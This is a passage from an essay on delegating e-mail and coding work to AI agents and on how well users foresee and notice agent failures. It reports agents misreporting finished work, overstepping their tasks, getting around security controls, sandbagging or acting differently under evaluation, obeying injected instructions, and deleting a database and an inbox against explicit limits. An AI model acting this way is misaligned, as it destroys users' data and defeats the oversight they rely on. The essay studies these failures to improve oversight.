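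Delegation is therefore now part of AI literacy. The OECD/EU framework covers which work to give an AI system, but it offers little guidance on how much power the system should have to do that work.

### Ethical literacy and design literacy

Nama's list combines two abilities. Ethical literacy is the ability to see who a delegated task affects, what one may rightly delegate and what one will have to answer for. Design literacy is the ability to specify the task's purpose, limits, escalation conditions and checks. Neither term has a settled definition, so these are working ones. The OECD and European Union list the lack of a shared understanding of even AI literacy in general among the obstacles to teaching it.

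The group leader's two failures illustrate the difference. Her failure with the manuscript was one of design, because she knew that it was confidential and that a leak would wrong her co-authors, but did not turn this knowledge into a limit the agent could follow. In the student's case, skill at writing limits would not have helped at first, because the group leader had not considered that automatic refusals might hurt students more than anyone else.

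A person can have one ability without the other. A landlord who programs for a living might restrict an agent's access correctly, then let it reject prospective tenants without considering whether he should leave that decision to software. Another landlord might worry about every applicant but not know how to stop the agent from sending a rejection.

Ethical literacy has to come first, because a delegator can only set limits to protect people she has thought about. She can practise it by listing everyone who will receive the agent's messages, everyone it may refuse and everyone whose information it will handle. For each person, she can then imagine that the agent has made a bad mistake and work out how she would explain it to them. If she would be ashamed of the explanation ("I let a program decide whether you deserved my time"), she should do that part of the work herself.

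### Supervising without watching

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied how people supervise automatic machines, among them remotely operated undersea equipment. Baum and colleagues take from his work five functions of a supervisor:

1. Plan what the task is and how to do it.
2. Teach the machine the plan.
3. Monitor the machine as it works.
4. Intervene when something goes wrong.
5. Learn from the result what to do better next time.

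The group leader plans by deciding which correspondence to hand over, and teaches by writing the instructions and setting the permissions. She would monitor by watching messages as they go out, and intervene by stopping one. She learns by reading the record and changing the instructions.

Automation makes the middle steps in this list less effective, because checking everything would use up the time the supervisor hoped to save, and her attention drifts as unusual events become familiar. Baum and colleagues conclude that most of the useful work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. A mail agent is also harder to supervise than the machines Sheridan studied. It was usually clear whether those machines had succeeded, for example whether an undersea arm had gripped a cable, but no instrument can show whether a mail agent was right to decline a meeting.

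Planning includes deciding whether to use an agent at all. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) ask software teams to justify that decision in writing before they build anything. The task should be open-ended, involve messy information and require actions in several systems. The team should also be able to check progress, contain the risks and state in advance how much the agent must improve on existing methods. The paper would rule out an agent if a fixed procedure already works well, nobody can verify the outcome, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes.

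Taken literally, the rule about irreversible actions would exclude any agent that sends e-mail. Arora and colleagues' hospital example suggests a more workable reading. In it, an agent prepares a patient's discharge, but only a clinician may sign the order. Similarly, the group leader can let her agent send trivial messages but only draft those that could do lasting damage. A booking page with two hours a week for students may serve them better than any agent.

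Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks requiring a lot of background information carry larger privacy risks. The mail agent needs information about the group's projects to identify which requests are important, but giving it more information increases how much it can leak.

### What the instructions should contain

Baum and colleagues divide a normative agenda into four kinds of content. Purposes are the goals the agent should pursue, with priorities for when they conflict. Authorisation boundaries limit what it may do, which data it may use and whom it may deal with. Considerations are the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules do not settle a case. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it must stop and ask a human, for instance when it is uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high or its recent actions form a worrying pattern.

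Arora and colleagues propose a more detailed document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, which has six parts:

- Purpose covers the goal, the criteria for success and the conditions for giving up, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. Arora and colleagues say that leaving out stop conditions is a common cause of runaway behaviour.
- Authority sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take.
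- Information and memory covers which sources the agent may trust, what it may remember and for how long.
- Coordination covers when it must ask a question, hand over the work or refer a conflict to a person.
- Assurance covers logs, checks during operation and tests with simulated attacks.
- Evolution covers what the team must test again when the model, tools or instructions change.

The three levels of authority are easy for a private delegator to adopt. The part on evolution also covers a problem she may not expect. Instructions that worked in March may work differently in April because the provider has replaced the model. But the policy has no section for considerations, and Arora and colleagues treat ethics as a separate concern. An agent following such a policy would have the rule that it must not refuse a student without approval, but not the reason for the rule, which it would need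 in cases the policy does not mention.

Neither scheme has much evidence yet. Arora and colleagues developed theirs with advice from two senior practitioners and say the next step is to test it on real systems. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and leave open how people write agendas in practice.

### One line rewritten as eight

Suppose the group leader first told her agent, "Look after my e-mail and calendar, answer what you can, and only bother me with what matters."

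This instruction permits both of the harms that followed. The agent can answer a request for an unpublished manuscript by attaching it. It also has to decide what matters, and the phrase "only bother me" encourages it to do so without asking. Because the instruction doesn't mention students or require a record, an agent could refuse the same student every week and still be following it.

A better version might read:

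1. Keep my correspondence moving and protect my research time, but if the two conflict with my students' access to me, the students come first.
2. Without asking me, you may sort mail, accept or move meetings, and send acknowledgements and practical replies.
3. Draft these but wait for my approval: any message with an attachment, and any refusal to a student or collaborator.
4. Never send, quote or summarise unpublished work to anyone outside the group, and never delete mail.
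5. Students often ask at short notice because they are stuck, so a late request may be an urgent one. Drafts belong to all their authors, not only to me.
6. Ask me if a message fits none of these lines, if two lines conflict, or if a message tries to give you instructions.
7. Alert me if any student has gone two weeks without a meeting, whatever the reason.
8. Every Friday, list each student's requests and last meeting, every attachment sent, and the decisions you found difficult.

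Line 1 gives the purposes and their order. Lines 2 to 4 follow the three levels of authority, and line 5 gives the considerations. Lines 6 and 7 are escalation triggers, and line 8 is a request for something to inspect. Line 7 would work even if the cause were a full calendar or a message in the spam folder, because she does not have to predict how a student might lose contact with her.

She should also enforce some of these lines through the software's settings. If it lets her block the manuscript folder and disable deletion, she should do both, because a model may not follow a written ban. Settings matter even more against instructions hidden in messages, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's text for a genuine command may not apply line 6 to it.

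The triggers must not fire too often. If lines 3 and 6 send her 12 of the day's 240 items and each takes a minute, she spends 12 minutes on them. If they send her 80, she spends 80 minutes and will probably start approving items without reading them.

Even this agenda misses some harms. For example, a doctoral student might write to request an hour to discuss "a complaint about Daniel", a postdoctoral researcher in the same group. The agent gives her the next free slot, as line 1 requires, and enters the meeting in the calendar under her subject line. The whole group can see the calendar, and Daniel reads the entry. The agent has not refused anyone, sent an attachment or revealed any research, and line 6 did not apply because the request looked like an ordinary meeting. Friday's report will show that the student got a prompt appointment, but not that Daniel learned of her complaint.

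### Why no agenda can be complete

The group leader could respond by telling the agent to hide the titles of all meetings. But then somebody may miss Thursday's safety briefing because it appeared only as "busy". A title's clarity is a reason to use it for the briefing but a reason not to use it for the complaint. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that moral reasons generally depend on context in this way.

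Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, extra information never cancels a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premise ψ still entails φ:

Γ ⊢ φ implies Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ

Practical reasoning does not follow this rule. The agent may provisionally conclude from "a student wants a meeting" and "calendar entries should be informative" that it should use the student's subject line. If it then learns that the subject is a complaint about someone who can read the calendar, the conclusion no longer follows, although both original statements remain true.

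The philosopher John Horty developed a formal way to handle such cases, which treats reasons as defaults that hold unless something defeats them. The group leader can do this informally by ranking her defaults, for instance by putting a person's privacy above the group's convenience. This helps only if somebody notices that privacy is at stake. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on tidy written dilemmas but had trouble picking out morally relevant facts from cluttered material, which is what most mailboxes contain.

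Listing every exception is also impractical, because just 20 yes-or-no facts about a message produce more than a million combinations. General rules cover many combinations at once, though, so this number does not prove that a complete agenda is impossible. That claim depends on Dancy's view, which Baum and colleagues adopt as a working assumption. They accept that repeated revision might eventually produce stable rules in some areas of work. That seems likely for room bookings, but much less likely for dealing with students.

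A delegator might try to close the gaps with a general clause. "Do nothing I would object to" covers every case, but it leaves the agent to judge what the delegator would object to. Restricting the agent to a list of approved actions prevents many surprises, but not those caused by an action on the list, as accepting meetings was here.

Some gaps exist because the delegator has not made up her mind. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and a conscientious group leader might not know which should come first until it happens. Baum and colleagues add that reasonable people in the same position would write different agendas. This is a good reason to show the agenda to the students and let them object.

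### Specify, run, inspect

The first version of the agenda will contain mistakes, so the delegator needs a way to find and correct them. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which she specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects the record and revises the agenda before the next run.

She can first run the agent on last month's mail, with sending disabled, and compare its drafts with what she wrote. She can then extend its authority in stages. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* recommends that teachers give an AI system more autonomy only as their students show they can supervise it. The group leader could apply this to herself by letting the agent send practical replies only after she has reliably found the mistakes in its drafts for a month.

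Inspection may reveal priorities that she held but had never written down, or cases in which the agent had to choose between two of her instructions, so that she has to decide which was more important. It also gives other people a chance to object. Baum and colleagues recommend inspecting at several intervals, from a check on a single doubtful action to a full review when her job or projects change.

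She should not rely on the Friday report alone, since the agent writes it. Reading a random sample from the sent folder is a useful check, but it reliably finds only common faults. If she reads 30 of the week's 1,200 items, she has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects a tenth of them, but only about a 26 per cent chance if it affects one in a hundred. To find patterns like the refusals, she would do better to group the record by person and compare how the agent treated each one.

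All of this takes time, and Baum and colleagues admit that people will not keep it up without support. They want organisations to treat the time as part of the job. Private users need a much shorter agenda. Someone who lets an agent buy groceries may need only a spending limit, a list of allergies and a rule that the agent must ask before replacing anything out of stock.

### Whether this is only management

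A sceptic could say none of this is new. In *The Practice of Management* (1954), Peter Drucker advised managers who delegate complex work to set goals and limits first, avoid interfering, and then assess the results. That is close to the cycle of specifying, running and inspecting. Economists who study principals and agents also recommend defining what an agent may do and requiring reports.

Much of this advice does carry over. Experienced managers know that they must state priorities and that one person can supervise only a limited number of subordinates. They may also have learned that senior people often give juniors too little information, and that juniors hesitate to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to be similarly hesitant, because models tend to please users and follow instructions. A manager who invites objections from her staff can adapt the habit by asking the agent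 to list what is unclear before it starts.

Other management tools work poorly on AI agents. Principal-agent theory in economics assumes that an agent has its own interests, which the principal can influence with pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal, but an AI agent has no salary to lose. Baum and colleagues replace the assumption of conflicting interests with misalignment, the possibility that training may have given the agent dispositions that differ from the delegator's wishes. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. A successful trial period may therefore be weaker evidence of how an AI agent will behave later than it would be for a new employee.

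A human assistant can also share responsibility. If he forwarded the manuscript, the co-author could ask him why, and he could be partly to blame. With an AI agent, the group leader has to answer for the work herself, with only a record to consult. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) likewise warns of an "agency gap" between AI agents and normal human agents.

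Agents can also fail in ways that few managers have had to consider. An agent may obey a command just because it appears in a stranger's message, which a human secretary, though also possible to deceive, would not normally do. A software update can change an agent's judgement overnight. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can apply the mistake to hundreds of messages in a day, whereas a secretary may repeat it only a few times before somebody mentions it.

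The sceptic is right that the core of the skill is ordinary management, but most people have never had an assistant, and software now offers one to anybody with a subscription. For them, ordinary management is a new skill. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* proposes teaching supervision as part of engineers' training, and a shorter version could suit other users. Neither Nama nor Baum and colleagues offer evidence on whether such training would improve what people do.

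People who already manage others have some habits that can mislead them when they delegate to AI. A manager who hears nothing from a good assistant can usually assume that nothing strange has come up, because the assistant would have mentioned it. In tests by Wen and colleagues, AI agents that were missing a detail most often carried on without any sign that they had noticed. A manager should therefore not take an agent's silence to mean that all is well.

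## Whether users can foresee and notice what an agent does

A delegator can set limits only against harms she foresees, and can correct only the harms she notices. Much of the dispute about responsibility depends on the factual question of how well people do either. If users cannot foresee even the kinds of harm that agents cause, the argument that no one may be to blame becomes much stronger. If they can foresee those kinds of harm but seldom notice them happening, a delegator must fulfill most of her duty before the agent starts.

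### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts that 82,951 people wrote between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities, mostly for users of coding agents or people who run language models themselves. The researchers looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task differently from how its user expected. Wrongly claiming to have fixed a bug counts as such a failure, but being unable to fix it does not.

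The researchers first read posts by hand until they had 120 that described such failures, and sorted these into categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories and brought the total to 23, in seven groups. They labelled the whole collection with a classifier built on a language model, and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

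| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Misstates its actions, its tools, its surroundings or its sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Oversteps its task or role, acts without asking, or asks needlessly | 15.7% |
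| Social norms | Flatters the user, gives in too easily or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Discloses data to people or tools that should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

Three of the 23 categories of failure matter most for a delegator's responsibility. The agent went beyond its task in 7.5 per cent of the failures, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2 per cent, and misreported what it had done in 10.3 per cent. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

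These percentages show how often each failure appears among complaints, not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many tasks the same people delegated without complaining. An agent might exceed its task once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, and the share could still be 7.5 per cent. People also tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and they cannot post about a failure they never noticed. The classifier was set up to avoid false alarms, which adds further error. On a sample that two researchers had labelled, about 95 per cent of its labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

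The same caution applies to changes over time. Adherence failures fell from about 31 to 21 per cent of the total over the 18 months, while complaints about endless or wasteful runs rose. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share of adherence failures could also have fallen just because other complaints became more common.

The collection does establish that all these kinds of failure happen to real users, outside laboratories. That is evidence about foreseeability, because a well-informed delegator could know about a kind of harm that thousands of people have described in public.

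### What experienced users remember and expect to notice

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026 to learn how common the failures are and how users see them. Nearly all used agents often; 45 per cent worked in software engineering and 32 per cent in research. The survey first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had fallen short of their expectations on a delegated task. Only 36 described a specific experience that counted as a delegation failure, while the rest gave vaguer or more general answers. All the answers together covered 14 of the 23 categories.

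The participants had experienced far more failures than they could recall unprompted. Each then read short scenarios, based on the Reddit posts, for five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. They said yes in 187 of 365 cases, and every category had happened to somebody. In an extreme example, no participant had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, and it made up only 1.3 per cent of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 participants who read about it had experienced it. Across all the categories, the number of participants who had experienced a failure had no real correlation with how often participants had recalled it or how often it appeared on Reddit.

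Poor recall matters because people plan with the examples that come to mind. A user who writes her instructions from memory will probably guard against the last few failures that annoyed her. A list of known failures could remind her of others she has seen but forgotten.

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, acting without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done. An agent's denial that it had a tool it did have was among the least severe.

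This finding is limited because participants judged how easy a failure would be to notice, and nobody tested whether they could notice one. Often they had only read about the failure. People may also rate a failure as more serious because it sounds hard to detect. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so a different group could have given a considerably different average.

People who had experienced one of the failures considered it less severe and easier to notice, and they were more willing to delegate again. Part of this may be a selection effect, because people can report a failure only if they noticed it. The experienced group therefore leaves out everyone whose agent failed in the same way undetected, so the survey cannot show that experience teaches people to notice failures.

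The survey shows that experienced users still have blind spots. In 64 of the 365 cases, participants considered the failure implausible, although the scenario came from actual reports. People who seldom use agents would probably dismiss more, but the survey did not include them. Mittal and colleagues found that researchers had paid the least attention to some of the failures users encounter most often, such as agents that keep running without making progress. They propose interfaces that would make delegated work easier to check.

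### Regret over an e-mail

Foreseeing a harm does not always lead people to guard against it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, the harness that ran the agent in the Shambaugh case. None of the students had used it before. They gave it five tasks, always in the same order:

1. Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents.
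2. Draft and send an e-mail asking a professor for clarification.
3. Compare three internship offers and recommend one.
4. Plan a two-day schedule.
5. Identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing.

The documents were invented and the e-mail went to a test account, but the agent actually sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students brought this up when they described the most confusing or risky part of the task, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to seek approval before acting. The e-mail task averaged 4.65 out of 5, and no other task averaged above 2.85. They also trusted the agent least on the e-mail task.

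Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": users regret an action they would not have authorised, even when the agent did it competently. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused much less concern, because the agent only gave advice and the student could review the file before submitting it. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without being asked.

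The saved file fits the definition of delegation regret better than the e-mail does. The task told students to have the message sent, so it is odd to say that the agent acted without authority. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. The students had authorised sending an e-mail, but none of them had approved the one the agent sent. A human assistant might well have shown them the draft without being told to.

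Before they started, 15 of the 20 had named security and unintended actions among their concerns, so most of them expected roughly this kind of trouble. They could have added one line telling the agent to show them the draft first. Perhaps they did not think of it, or assumed that any well-designed system would pause before an irreversible step. Either way, they had foreseen the general risk but did not connect it to the instruction they were typing.

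The study is small, and the students were more technically skilled than most users. Because the tasks always came in the same order, the researchers could not separate the effect of the e-mail from the effect of seeing the agent act on the outside world for the first time. The students also rated the e-mail task as the least successful of the five, so some of their regret may have been about the quality of the agent's work. An agent that showed drafts by default might have caused no regret.

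### Why watching fails

Psychologists studied the difficulty of supervising machines long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to watch for the rare occasions when the machine fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practise, so the operator has to take over in difficult situations with little recent practice.

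In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse includes failing to monitor a machine because it has worked well so far, which researchers call complacency. That word can be unfair, because a person who has seen a machine succeed 500 times has good reason to check it less often, even though the next case may be a failure that looks exactly like the earlier successes.

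Some of this research concerned aircraft and control rooms, where trained operators watched specialised instruments. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people have the same difficulty with AI agents. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

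They corrected the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Corrected it by this route | 26 |

Two more participants corrected the fault by other means. The first row of the table is the most surprising, because nearly everyone made some effort to check. But many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example did not necessarily reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have immediately shown a nonzero balance.

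Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users. Skill in Python did help, as the six beginners corrected 17 per cent of the silent faults and the seven advanced programmers corrected 57 per cent, though these groups are small. Knowing how to do the task seems to matter more than experience with agents for catching this kind of error.

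Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants corrected half of the silent faults that came directly after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most a hint, though it fits older research on complacency in which a single success can restore trust.

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults, and some were much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 75 per cent in the billing task and 8 per cent in another. The overall catch rate of 39 per cent therefore applies to this set of faults and cannot be used to predict how many errors users miss in their own work.

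Other evidence suggests that practitioners do more than watch agents work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent acts, when the user's attention has not yet had time to drift. However, interviews cannot show how well these methods work.

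### What people do when an agent asks

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions so that users do not have to watch everything. The best data on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

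That figure alone does not show carelessness. If 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, an attentive user would also approve 97 per cent. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan describes the proposed work in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission request often shows a single technical command.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic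 check, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people perform. Even if real users refused three times as often, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides independent evidence about people outside the software industry. In an online experiment, 113 Americans supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants had to approve every action. They let through 40.3 per cent of the seven extra ones, with large differences between actions:

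- 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.
- 35 per cent allowed the assistant to read their bank transactions.
- 21 per cent allowed a public post saying that they were travelling.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the whole study took about 11 minutes. Many participants probably thought the extra actions were helpful, and a person who accepts a $12 insurance policy when an assistant offers it has in a sense authorised the purchase. The result still matters for anyone who relies on permission requests to keep an agent within its original task. The request comes with a plausible reason, and the user judges whether the action seems reasonable rather than whether she wanted it done.

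Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Some changed their minds within minutes. Participants who had said beforehand that an assistant should never take a certain action approved it in 24 of the 56 cases where they were later asked.

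Yan found that participants in every group felt highly in control. The setting was simulated and nobody's money was at risk. Some participants joined later, and all of them went into the group that set rules, but the main result was similar without them. The experiment suggests that people can recognise a category of risk in advance and still be unwilling to commit to a limit.

Users may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, so *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review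 contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent, but now do so by stepping in when something needs correcting.

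That may be right, but interruptions show only that users react to what they can see. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A fault they can't see gives them no reason to interrupt, so frequent interruptions are consistent with the poor results that Dissanayake and colleagues found.

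Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of individual actions, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The share would be much higher for an email agent, since it cannot take back anything it sends.

### Two deletions

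In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which contained records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

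Lemkin had specified the limit clearly, so vague instructions did not cause the failure. He could have foreseen that the agent might breach the limit, because he had already complained that it was making unrequested changes and inventing data. It is much less clear that he could have expected it to destroy the whole database. He had no chance to stop the command, because he had stated his ban only in a conversation and the software did not enforce it. Beforehand, he could have kept the agent away from live data or made his own copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. A customer could reasonably have assumed that this protection already existed.

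In the second case, which Yan recounts from a report in the magazine Fast Company, an AI safety director at Meta told an agent in 2026 to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation, and it carried on after she told it to stop.

Her short instruction covered the harm completely, because an agent that confirmed before acting could not have deleted anything without her consent. She was also better placed than almost any other user to know that a model may not follow an instruction. Unlike Lemkin, she noticed the deletions while they were happening. But her order to stop was another instruction to an agent that was already failing to follow the first. Shutting down the program or cutting off its access to the mailbox would not have required the agent to follow instructions. How many messages a user can save that way depends on how quickly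 she can reach the controls, and an agent can delete many messages while she looks for a settings page.

Both users had stated a limit and had reason to know that agents sometimes break limits. Such breaches may be rare, as they were in the tests by Huang and colleagues when the instructions were complete. But a rare breach can still be foreseeable, and a low failure rate offers little reassurance when one breach can destroy the only copy of something.

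### Which harms a delegator can foresee

The evidence shows that foreseeing what an agent might do and noticing what it has done are separate abilities, though people easily confuse them. A user may know that agents misreport their work and still believe a particular false report, or she may immediately notice a harm she would never have predicted.

| Harm | Can a user foresee this type? | Can she notice it in time? |
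|---|---|---|
| The agent sends or deletes something against instructions | Yes, if it has the access | Seldom, because the act takes seconds |
| It does more than she asked | Yes | Often, if she compares the files before and after |
| It reports work it has not done | Yes | Only by checking the work itself |
| It makes a subtle mistake in the work | Only as "some mistake" | Sometimes, if she knows the subject well |
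| It gets around a security control | Experts can, but many users would not think of it | Seldom |
| Its reasonable decisions add up to an unfair pattern | Seldom at first | Only by looking at many decisions together |

The answers in the first three rows apply to a user who knows what other people have reported. Thousands of these reports are now public, but even frequent users dismissed some documented failures as implausible.

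If a user can foresee a harm but is unlikely to notice it in time, she needs to take precautions before the agent starts. She can restrict what the agent may do and keep a copy of anything she could not bear to lose. Neither requires her to predict the particular act or stay alert for hours. Permission requests protect her less than they appear to, since most testers approved a plainly dangerous command when shown it.

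Subtle mistakes and unfair patterns are harder to guard against, because the agent can make them with the same permissions it needs to do its job. An agent that is allowed to write code may write bad code, and one that is allowed to decline meetings may decline too many from the same student. The group leader can expect her agent to make mistakes, but until she has seen some of its work she may have no idea which ones to look for.

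Careful users will therefore still miss some harms, and how good their excuse is depends on the kind of harm. A user who lets an agent delete the only copy of her records can hardly claim that the deletion was unforeseeable. A user who checks the work thoroughly but misses a mistake that only a specialist would have caught has a much better excuse, although people may fairly ask why she delegated work she couldn't judge.

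## Training users or redesigning systems

Better training would help users catch some of the harms they now miss, and better software would prevent others or make them obvious to anyone. Few authors reject either remedy, but they disagree about which to rely on more, and their answers affect whom people can fairly blame for a failure.

### The case against relying on literacy

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check what an AI system does, but that the means of doing so are "virtually absent". They argue from existing research and present no new data. They think developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users. A user has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging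 safety and foreseeing consequences. The agent's plans, tool calls and messages pile up faster than she can review them, and some disappear as it works.

Users' skill is of little use without information about what the system did. Suppose the mail agent's daily summary reads "14 meeting requests handled". However well the group leader understands agents, she cannot tell from that line that one student has just received a fifth refusal. Her training might prompt her to look further, but this line gives her no more reason to do so than any other.

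Defaults also reach people that courses miss. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, a default preview would have given every student a chance to stop the e-mail, including those who had never considered the risk. But the study did not test such a default, and a default protects only people who leave it on. Many experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it run without approvals.

The objection about fairness is harder to answer, because training changes what a person can be expected to know but may not change what she can do. Suppose the university gives a half-day course to the junior administrator who approves 240 items a day. She still has only seconds for each item and cannot change the agent's settings. After a leak, the university can use her course certificate as evidence that she knew the risks. The course may therefore shift blame onto her without making a leak less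 likely.

Mitchell and colleagues would change the overseer's job instead. They recommend that employers choose overseers with the expertise to evaluate the work, exclude anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and drop output targets that penalise careful checking.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could spread from one user to others. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as approval rates. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user's oversight worse. They do not claim to have observed this loop in a deployed agent. If it exists, teaching a few users to be more careful would do little to stop it.

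### What better design cannot supply

The literacy side can reply that no designer knows what the group leader owes her students. Software can show her every refusal, but she has to recognise that refusing a struggling student is worse than refusing a salesman. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, extends this reply by imagining an AI system that carries out every specified task flawlessly. Even then, people would have to decide which goals it should serve, whose interests count and who must answer for the result. They would also need to be able to give reasons, challenge decisions, and refuse or revise an arrangement.

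Yao nevertheless calls AI literacy insufficient on its own, because competent users cannot fix a system that gives them no role. He adds that an appeal process has little value to people who have not learned to use it. The same is true of most controls. A permissions page, for example, does not protect a user who never opens it or cannot tell which permission matters.

How users respond to failures supports this. Mittal and colleagues asked their survey participants how they would prevent each failure from recurring. The most common proposal, at 36 per cent, was to change the instructions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to change the instructions or check more by hand. Changing an instruction is quicker, but a permission that the software enforces gives stronger protection.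 These users had apparently learned from experience which fixes were convenient, and a course could teach them when they need a stronger one.

Evidence also suggests that people lack a skill worth teaching, which is putting enough information in a request. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* describes a study of beginners whose written requests had failed to produce working code. Replacing their informal words with correct technical terms mostly did not help. Success depended on whether a request contained enough information about inputs, outputs, exceptions and limits, and many beginners reworded failed requests without adding any. The study does not show that a course would solve this problem.

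Mitchell and colleagues include training among their remedies. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Companies may hesitate to sell such systems unless customers understand why an agent that interrupts them might be better.

### What training has been shown to do

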